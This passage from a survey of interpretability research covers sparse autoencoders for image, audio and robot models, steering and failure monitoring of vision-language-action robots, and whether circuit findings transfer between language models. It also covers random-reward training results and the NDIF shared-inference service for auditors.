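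The user lists the components to record in a settings file, and hooks copy their outputs to a database. This suits probing, but steering requires extra code. Sheta and colleagues trained probes on eight of the models to answer questions about the colour, shape, size, material and number of objects in simple computer-generated scenes. They also trained control probes on shuffled answers to see how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many questions, while those on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than the controls.

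Prisma does a similar job for image and video encoders. It supports more than 75 models and uses the same style of hook names as TransformerLens, so researchers can move between the two. It also includes more than 80 ready-made SAEs for the base versions of CLIP and DINO, two widely used image encoders. These SAEs don't fit the larger versions of the encoders that Krojer and colleagues used in their VLMs.

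SAEs for images also behave differently from those for text. In one CLIP model, more than 500 features were active for each patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. This makes an activation harder to interpret, because a researcher has to consider hundreds of features at once. Joseph and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that each patch simply has more to represent. The CLIP model divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens. Spreading the same number of active features over 1,024 tokens would give

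500 × 50 / 1,024 ≈ 24 per token

which is within the range for text. They also suggest that training methods borrowed from language models may not suit images.

### Speech, video and image generation

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for every encoder layer of small versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and HuBERT, another speech model. They found only one earlier paper that used SAEs on audio, and it was about music. To name a feature, they joined the moments of sound that activated it into clips, had one model caption the clips, and had a language model summarise the captions. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, and steering with the features reduced these false detections by 70% with little effect on its transcriptions.

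Work on models that hold spoken conversations is just as recent. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, describe their SAE method as the first mechanistic interpretability framework for audio language models. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model each clip as audio and, separately, as a caption it had written, which left out emotion. Its middle layers represented the true source of the sound, the speaker's role or the speaker's emotion only when it was given the audio. An auditor who tested the model only with transcripts would miss any behaviour that depends on these.

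*Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines models that fail to use a speaker's tone. It uses tools from research on text-only models, but has to track information through the audio components as well as the language model.

Research on video has mostly studied models that classify or encode clips. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) looks for a circuit in a 12-layer video classifier, and *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) steers VideoMAE, a video encoder. The second paper notes that the internal representations of physics in video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are still hard to interpret.

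Image generators give researchers many more places to attach a hook. A typical one has a text encoder, a network that removes noise over several steps, and a decoder that produces the picture. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that covers all three. In one test, they tried to make SDXL-Turbo add spectacles to its pictures by changing activations in 70 layers over four steps, or 280 combinations of layer and step. With 50 steps, there would be 3,500. Changing the early part of the network worked for a picture of Simba, the cartoon lion, but changing the late part worked best for Jack Sparrow, the film pirate.

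Researchers have applied more advanced methods to a few image generators. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Flux 1 and used them to steer the images it generates. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for the same model family, which let researchers trace how one feature affects another. Flux and SDXL-Turbo, like Whisper and Qwen3-Omni, have public weights.

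### Steering a robot arm

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied a method for text models to robot models almost unchanged in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They scored the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream against the model's vocabulary, and grouped neurons whose top words had meanings such as "fast", "slow" or "up". They then set every neuron in a group to a fixed value while the robot model ran.

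The researchers did this in OpenVLA with a hook on `down_proj`, the same component as in the three-neuron experiment on Llama. Their version of π0-FAST, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, was written in JAX, and they had to change the model's own code.

Researchers tested OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. Increasing the activation of the "fast" neurons made the arm move about 28% farther on average than increasing that of the "slow" ones. They then ran π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm. The model had not been trained on data from this robot, so they first trained it further on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at different heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at different speeds.

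In ten trials per setting, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. But the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the robot's normal movements were already high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the researchers recorded what each steered version would have done next, so the test doesn't show how a robot would behave if it were steered for a whole task.

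### Averaging over positions

Researchers often average activations over all positions to get one vector per input. This may do little harm in a text classifier, but in the action expert of π0.5, the 50 positions hold 50 successive movements. Suppose, to simplify, that +1 keeps the gripper open and −1 closes it. If the first 25 positions hold +1 and the last 25 hold −1, the average is 0, and the information about when to close the gripper is lost.

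Grant, Zhao and Wang tested this on five vision-language-action models (VLAs) in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). They replaced each model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction while the model controlled a simulated robot. One set of SAEs processed each position separately, and another used the average over positions. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

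| Model | Separate positions | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |

Wulff and Cangelosi summarise the study as showing that averaging destroys information needed for action, which is true of π0.5 but not of VLAs in general. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, also recovered when Grant and colleagues wrote the reconstruction back into it in a different way.

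The usual quality score did not reveal the failure in π0.5, because the SAEs that used averages still reproduced more than 95% of the variation in its activations. An auditor who relied on that score could draw conclusions from an SAE that had lost information the robot needs for its task.

SAEs were even harder to use on the original OpenVLA. Inserting one at any layer except the last reduced success to zero. A small error in an activation can move the output into a neighbouring bin, and each wrong bin affects later outputs.

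### Why robots reach for the wrong place

Vision-language-action models can succeed in more than 90% of LIBERO tasks and still fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres. Behavioural tests revealed this weakness, and researchers have since examined the models' internals to look for its cause.

Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot attempted another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials, π0.5 followed the movements of the recorded task instead of responding to the scene. Results for the other models varied. GR00T N1.5 scored 57% on the same measure, not far above the roughly 50% that random changes produced in π0.5.

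They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, inserting activations from a block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials. Without the inserted activations, the arm never switched tasks. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

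The result suggests that the action expert stores movements towards fixed places, not a general way of reaching for an object. But inserting activations puts the model in an unusual state, and the physical experiment covered only one pair of tasks.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked for the cause without inserting activations from another task. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, even though its attention at the object's name had moved to the new position.

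They then blocked two routes by which the instruction reaches the action expert. One goes through the image tokens, which in π0.5 can draw on the instruction, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the movements. Under a strict count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model could locate the object, but the direct route often sent the arm to the position learned in training.

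Zhang and colleagues used this finding to partly fix the problem. They strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one, which raised the success rate with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training. A behavioural test could have shown that the robot reached for the wrong place, but not which route to suppress.

### Do robots follow their instructions?

A robot that performs the right task may be responding to the scene rather than to its instruction. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of one group of LIBERO tasks with no instruction, but only 12% of another group in which the scene didn't make the goal clear. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Probes could identify the type of instruction from the models' activations with over 99% accuracy, even when the instruction had little effect on behaviour.

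Wulff and Cangelosi studied where language affects the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction. Instead of testing every layer directly, they mainly used a gradient-based shortcut called attribution patching:

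estimated effect = (a − a′) · g

Here a is an activation with the original instruction, a′ is the same activation with the changed instruction, and g is a gradient that measures how sensitive the model's error is to that activation.

By this estimate, reversing directions had the largest effect on both models, and naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. But when the researchers checked some layers directly, the estimates matched the true effects closely in GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) and hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates even had the wrong sign in several layers. The results for GR00T N1.7 are therefore much more reliable.

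The study also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it can show that changing "left" to "right" affects the predicted movement, but not that the robot would move to the right.

### Monitoring a robot for failures

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called MIND that is meant to detect a failure and explain it. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND checks for a feature linked to closing the gripper and another linked to being near the bowl. If only the first is active, it reports an early decision to close.

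This depends on naming the features correctly. Ahmed and colleagues drew up a list of concepts in advance and compared each feature with the robot's recorded state:

precision = times the feature is active and the concept is true / times the feature is active

recall = times the feature is active and the concept is true / times the concept is true

A feature got a name only if both figures were high enough, and the name counted as reliable only if it also held on new recordings. For movement concepts in OpenVLA, the researchers also forced the feature on and watched the arm. In 12 of 14 cases, the share of movements in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

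They tested the monitor on OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA in simulation, and on a physical robot running π0.5. On π0.5, it scored 0.991 and a monitor using the raw activations scored 0.988, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. SAEs barely improved detection by this measure, but they halved the number of false alarms and gave the operator a possible reason for each alarm.

In an earlier, less encouraging study, Swann and colleagues found that at most one in ten SAE features in VLAs was general, and that most responded only to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging over positions, which their own method avoids. But they also changed how features are named, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

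### Which robots do researchers study?

The same models recur throughout this work.

| Study | VLAs | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Simulation and a UR5 arm |
| Grant and colleagues | π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 | Simulation; π0.5 also on a UR10e arm |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5, GR00T N1.7 | Recorded demonstrations |
| Zhang and colleagues | π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA, SmolVLA | Simulation |
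| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, LingBot-VLA | Simulation; π0.5 also on a physical robot |

Four of the five studies include OpenVLA or its OFT version, and four include π0.5. Both models have public weights and code, and anyone can download versions already trained for LIBERO. Wulff and Cangelosi used such versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Choosing a familiar model also lets researchers compare their results with earlier work, as Zhang and colleagues could with π0.5.

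Commercial systems are missing from the table. Waymo and Tesla have not published the weights of the networks that drive their cars. Figure has not published the weights of Helix, which controls its humanoid robots, and Google DeepMind has not published those of Gemini Robotics. Outsiders would need the company's permission to attach a hook to any of these networks, and the embedded evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 concern language models.

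Even a company with open-weight models may have newer ones that nobody outside the company has examined. Physical Intelligence has since introduced π0.7, and Grant and colleagues say nobody has explored whether its new abilities come from combining skills or from memorising more movements.

### Tools, weights or physical tests?

Closed weights are the main obstacle to auditing commercial robots and vehicles. Better hook libraries or cheaper test sites wouldn't help an outsider who can't obtain any activations.

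For open-weight robot models, a lack of tools slows research but doesn't prevent it. Vision-language-action models have no widely used counterpart to TransformerLens, so teams write their own hooks, which they can do because the models are small enough to run on one or a few GPUs. Ready-made resources are beginning to appear. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and published a website for exploring them.

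The cost of physical testing mostly limits how much each study can prove. It isn't prohibitive, since five of the six earlier vision-language-action (VLA) studies that Grant and colleagues list used a real robot. But their own study included more than 420,000 trials in simulation and only 23 to 26 per condition in its main physical experiment. All their comparisons between models come from simulation. Häon and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because training them takes a lot of data, which is expensive to collect with robots.

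Physical tests also make it harder to tell which model the results apply to. Häon et al. and Grant et al. each had to train a downloaded model further before it could control their robot arm. A manufacturer would normally do the same for its own robot, so an auditor would need the final version of the model and, ideally, the robot itself.

Auditors can learn a great deal from behavioural tests without access to a model's internals. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus change conditions such as an object's position or the camera angle and measure how often the robot still succeeds. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which small changes in position reduced OpenVLA and π0 to zero successes, while π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of attempts. A buyer could reject a robot on that evidence without knowing why it failed.

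Engineering standards for robots and cars deal with hazards directly. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers safeguards such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force near people. For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faulty electronics, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise when a system works as designed but misinterprets a situation. US regulators also require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

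These safeguards can work whatever causes a bad movement. An emergency stop halts an arm whether its model misread the scene or failed to follow the instruction. But Häon and colleagues point out that manufacturers have traditionally certified robots for individual tasks in factories and warehouses, whereas VLAs are expected to work in new places without task-specific preparation. A manufacturer can't test its robot in every kitchen in advance, so it would benefit from knowing whether the robot has learned to find a cup or only to reach for where cups usually stood in training.

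## Do findings on well-studied models hold for others?

Robotics researchers have found that a method can work on one model and fail on another. Averaging over positions, for example, worked on only one of the two models GR00T N1.5 and π0.5. The same problem could affect language models, because researchers study only a few of them closely. If all models work in much the same way internally, an auditor can learn about an unfamiliar one from research on GPT-2 or Llama, and it matters little that other models get less attention. If they don't, the field may be wasting substantial effort on small models and should study the important ones directly, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

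So far, researchers have found that models often share simple features and sometimes share broad algorithms. The attention heads and layers that carry out the same computation usually differ between models, and some findings did not hold for the next model researchers tested.

### The universality hypothesis

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines universality as several models developing the same features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a strong version, in which every neural network trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques develops the same core features and circuits. If the strong version holds, researchers could compile what *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls a "periodic table" of neural circuits and use it to identify the parts of each new model.

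Barez and colleagues distinguish the two forms slightly differently in their November 2026 survey. Under weak universality, models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently. Under strong universality, their internal representations converge too. The survey reports good support for the weak form, since similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. The strong form has less support, because the evidence for it comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

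For an auditor, it helps to separate three claims:

| Claim | What the models have in common | What an auditor could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | They represent the same concepts | A list of concepts to look for |
| Shared circuits | They produce a behaviour by the same steps | An explanation of the behaviour |
| Shared methods | The same procedure gives valid results on each | The procedure, but not its results |

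One claim can be true without the others. Two models could represent the same concept but compute it differently, and a probe can work on models that have little else in common.

### Do different models learn the same features?

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Their shared architecture and training data gave them the best possible chance of matching. Yet only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The review adds that this figure may understate the similarity, because a neuron that responds to several concepts is a poor unit of comparison.

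Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, therefore compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. They used Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million weights. After recording both models' features on a million tokens, they searched for the closest Mamba match to each Pythia feature:

best match for feature i = max over j of correlation(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ lists the activations of Pythia's feature i, and bⱼ lists those of Mamba's feature j. A score of 1 means the two features' activations rise and fall together perfectly. The researchers made two further comparisons to see how much of any mismatch came from the architecture.

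| Comparison | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the feature similarity score by only 0.02 more than changing the random initialization. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Results were similar for RWKV, another recurrent design. Individual neurons, unlike features, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

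This is good evidence for shared features, but the conditions were favourable. The two models were about the same size, were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer. Models from rival companies usually differ in all three ways.

The features that matched best were the simplest, such as those for a single word, a prefix or a punctuation mark. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both models responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. An auditor is more likely to care about complex concepts such as deception, which match less closely. Wang and colleagues also caution that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may differ more between models.

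### Do they use the same circuits?

The clearest evidence for shared circuits comes from models in the same family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, across 300 billion tokens of training. One circuit completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The overall algorithm stayed the same even when individual components changed, sometimes late in training. Larger models used more components for the same task. The paper concludes that circuits in small models can be informative about larger ones.

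The result does not fully carry over to other model families. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium use the same circuit for the Mary-and-John task, but that Pythia models use a different one. For this task, a 40-fold difference in size within Pythia affects the circuit less than the difference between Pythia and GPT-2 does.

A different random start alone can change a circuit. *A Practical Review* describes two models that both learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, but with qualitatively different circuits.

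Comparing circuits is also difficult because researchers may have misunderstood one of them. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2024 study called this explanation incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 study then found both incomplete. Claims that two large models share a circuit therefore need caution, since researchers have had to revise their explanations of even small networks.

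Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared circuit in Mamba. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B. Transformers do this with two kinds of attention head. One records, for each token, the token before it, and the other, the induction head, uses that record to find B.

Mamba has no attention heads, so researchers swapped parts of its internal state between prompts to see which ones mattered. The state in layer 17 had the largest effect. A small component that mixes neighbouring tokens combined A and B and wrote them into this state, and the model later retrieved B from it. The algorithm is much the same as in a transformer, but Mamba stores the information one position late, at the token after B. Swapping the state's input at that position sharply reduced the model's score for B, while swapping it elsewhere made little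 difference. Someone who repeated a transformer experiment on Mamba and looked only at B's position would have missed this effect.

### A finding that only partly held on Llama

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier study of how models resolve a conflict between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. Given a typical prompt, "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google".

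The original study used GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B. It found that attention blocks affected the choice between the factual and false answers more than MLPs did, and that a few specialised heads largely determined it. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed both findings on the same two models. In GPT-2 Small, they raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46% by multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five.

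In Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, recall and copying still competed, but the specialised heads were mostly missing. One head strongly promoted the false answer, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that promoted the false answer, or boosting the two that most promoted the true one, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

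Llama may actually spread this work over more heads, or the study may have missed the important ones because it used the logit lens, which can be unreliable on larger models. Without a second method, nobody can tell whether the circuit or the tool failed to transfer.

Some findings did not hold across topics even within GPT-2 Small. The original study reported that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". Over half the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of their subjects, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007", contained the answer. The pattern was absent for topics such as entertainment. Boosting the two heads produced mostly factual answers in only three categories, all related to technology or vehicles.

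The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 Small gave the factual answer about half the time without any change to its heads. An auditor who relied on the original study could therefore have been wrong about GPT-2 Small as well as Llama.

### Can researchers test for a shared mechanism directly?

Finding a circuit in every new model takes a lot of work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models solve a task by the same method without first describing that method. If the models do use the same method, researchers could study the smaller one and apply the explanation to the larger one.

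The test creates variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. It then compares the models' internal representations and asks whether each model is closer to its own variant or to the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer,

score = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the two models work the same way, neither should be consistently closer, so p is about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, p is 1 and the score is 0.

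Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, which was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers that used the same solution scored high against one another. The four solutions that sorted the list scored 0.43 on average against one another, and 0.01 against the two that counted duplicates. The score can show partial similarity as well as a match.

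On the Mary-and-John task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. These results agree with the earlier circuit studies and suggest that, for this task, a researcher could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B.

The test does not yet save auditors work. To create the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were irrelevant to the task, which they learned from published circuits. Nobody knows this for an unexamined model. They also tested no language model with more than about three billion weights. A match on one task is not evidence of a match on others, so an auditor would have to repeat the test for each behaviour of interest.

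### Do the same methods work?

Methods transfer more easily than results. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering, trained lenses, knowledge editing (changing weights to alter a fact the model has learned) and evaluations of circuits to non-transformer architectures (Mamba or RWKV), with varying success. But researchers developed and tested most of these methods on transformers that generate one token at a time, and some of the methods' assumptions don't hold for other models.

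Many experiments judge a change by its effect on the next token. A diffusion language model fills in many positions together, so there may be no single next token to measure. In a mixture-of-experts model, replacing an activation in one layer may cause routers in later layers to choose different experts. The final answer then reflects both changes, and their effects are hard to separate.

Even when a method transfers, researchers have to apply it separately to each model, because a probe or SAE fitted to one model generally won't work on another.

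### Random rewards and Qwen models

Training results from one model family can fail to hold for others. In a common method for improving mathematical reasoning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the checking program with a coin toss in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

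Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a habit the Qwen model already had, writing out its reasoning as Python code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, the model got 60.9% of answers right with code and 28.0% without, so its overall accuracy was

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% ≈ 49.4%

If the model had used code every time and nothing else had changed, its accuracy would have risen only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Using code more often can therefore explain part of the improvement, but the model must also have become more accurate in other ways.

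*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, and again random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not a Llama model. It attributes the difference to memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, gives the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%.

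Later work found the effect in models other than Qwen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found them in OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. The gains depended heavily on which checkpoint from the model's original training they started with. At the end of the first stage, random rewards added 4.3 points on average. Across twelve checkpoints from the second stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The largest gain came from a checkpoint soon after that stage began, though only four of its eight runs improved greatly.

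The Qwen gains also depend on the prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced the gains with a narrow set of maths prompts, but they almost vanished with a broader set. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as an open question.

Random rewards can improve models other than Qwen too. But the original warning about relying on Qwen still applies, because many researchers had tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other model families and often found no improvement. A researcher who tested only on Qwen could have mistaken an effect specific to Qwen for a general result about training.

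These experiments show how a popular model family can mislead a whole field, but they measured test scores, not activations, so they don't show that interpretability findings fail to transfer. Interpretability researchers could still run into the same problem with Qwen3, which Nanda recommends to newcomers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorised test questions in Qwen3-8B as well, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2. A researcher who used those questions to study Qwen3's reasoning might be studying its recall instead.

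### What can an auditor assume about an unexamined model?

An auditor can reasonably expect a new language model to have features for common words and punctuation, and some way of continuing patterns from earlier in the text. Research on other models can also suggest which concepts to look for and roughly which layers to examine first. The auditor still needs to test these expectations on the new model before reporting them as findings.

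An auditor should not assume that the heads, neurons or layers that matter in one model also matter in another, or that a steering strength or alarm threshold will carry over. A smaller model from the same family is a better guide than a model from another family, but the evidence for this comes mainly from Pythia, whose models share a training recipe. Companies can change the data or architecture between sizes and versions, as Alibaba did between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

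Assuming that something is absent is especially risky. If researchers find no circuit for deception in one model, another model may still have one, and so may the parts of the first model they did not examine. Barez and colleagues recommend stating exactly what a search covered, for example that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

An auditor using a probe to detect lying in a new model has to collect activations from that model, fit the probe and test it on examples with known answers, including some that resemble the product's real use. If the developer doesn't allow access to activations, research on other models can't replace that access, but it can suggest better behavioural tests. For example, experiments on GPT-2 Small suggest checking whether a model is more likely to repeat a false claim when the prompt encourages copying than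 when the model is asked a direct question.

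## Can shared infrastructure bring more systems under scrutiny?

Findings about one model may not hold for another, so auditors need to examine each system directly. Few can afford the machines and tools to do this, but they could share them. The most ambitious attempt is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free American service that runs large open-weight models and lets researchers send experiments to them. Other projects share trained features, test sets and experiment code. These projects mostly make it easier to study models that researchers already favour.

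### Sending an experiment to a model

Researchers who want to look inside a large model normally have to obtain a cluster and load the weights themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, whose count of 184 papers showed how far research lagged behind the best models, built NDIF to remove both steps. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight and adds `remote=True` to one line. NNsight sends the experiment to NDIF, where the model is already running.

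For this to work, the group had to separate the experiment from the code that runs the model. They treat the model as a graph with two kinds of node: values, such as activations, and operations, such as the final multiplication in an MLP. The experiment is a smaller graph of the same kind, called the intervention graph. Two types of connection join it to the model:

- A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the experiment.
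- A setter carries a value from the experiment to an operation in the model.

In the three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a getter retrieves the input to `down_proj` in layer 16. The experiment sets three entries of that input to 10, and a setter passes the altered input to `down_proj`. A separate getter retrieves the model's output so the researcher can see the answer.

The combined graph can't contain a cycle, so an edit can't use a value to change the input of any operation that value depends on. An experiment can read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 50 in the same forward pass. Doing the reverse takes two runs, because the activations in layer 50 depend on those in layer 5. The researcher has to save the value from the first run and insert it in the second.

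NNsight can save an intervention graph as a text file, so another team can rerun exactly the same experiment without rebuilding the original set-up.

The library has since moved away from this design. NDIF (2025) announced in June 2025 that version 0.5 could run any code inside an experiment. According to NNsight's project notes, the researcher's code in the newer design runs in a separate thread and pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet, until a hook supplies it. Researchers have to write their edits in the order the model reaches them, which has much the same effect as the rule against cycles.

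### Sharing one loaded model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a remote experiment in roughly these steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads the model's structure from Hugging Face, without the weights. NNsight can use this to catch many errors before sending anything.
2. NDIF's front-end server receives the experiment and passes it to the GPUs that hold the model.
3. If the model occupies several GPUs, each one gets the whole experiment but works with only its own share of the weights.
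4. NDIF runs the model and the experiment together, then stores the values that the researcher asked to save. The researcher's computer downloads them.

University clusters usually lend each team whole machines, and each team loads its own copy of a model. If ten teams wanted to study Llama 3.1 405B, their copies would take up about 8.1 terabytes of GPU memory at 16-bit precision, while NDIF needs only one copy, at 0.81 terabytes. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may last only a fraction of a second, so many people can use the same copy.

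Sharing a model is safe only if one person's experiment can't affect another's. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run arbitrary code, so each needed a separate copy of the model. The intervention graph avoided this problem because it described temporary edits and left the shared model unchanged. Now that NNsight accepts ordinary Python, NDIF has to isolate its users in another way.

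### Is it faster than the alternatives?

Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, splits a model's layers across volunteers' computers. It differs from NDIF mainly in where the experiment runs.

| | Own copy on a cluster | Petals | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loads the model | Each researcher | Volunteers, who each host some layers | The service, once for everyone |
| Where the experiment's code runs | On the researcher's share of the cluster | On the researcher's own computer | On the service's GPUs |
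| What crosses the network during a run | Nothing | Activations, in both directions | The experiment and the saved results |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running OPT models through NDIF with running a private copy, using models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They used activation patching, which inserts activations from one run into another, on 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The time needed to load a private copy grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF had already loaded the model. Communicating with NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each experiment, but NDIF was still faster for models with three billion weights or more.

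Loading time matters most for short experiments. A team that loads a model once and works with it all day would notice little difference.

NDIF and Petals ran at similar speeds when the researchers only wanted a model's output. NDIF was much faster when they changed activations, because Petals had to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide, the activations after one layer for 1,000 tokens take up

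1,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 33 megabytes

On the test network, which carried about 60 megabytes a second, the round trip would take just over a second for each layer the researcher changed. NDIF can make the change and measure its effect on the server, then return a single number.

The test with Petals used private copies of both services on one 49-gigabyte GPU, so it couldn't measure how long users wait for one another or how either service performs on a model that needs many GPUs.

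### Which models does NDIF host?

NDIF's *Get Started* lists Llama 3.1 models of various sizes and DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the older GPT-J, and FLUX.1-Schnell, an image generator. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints from training.

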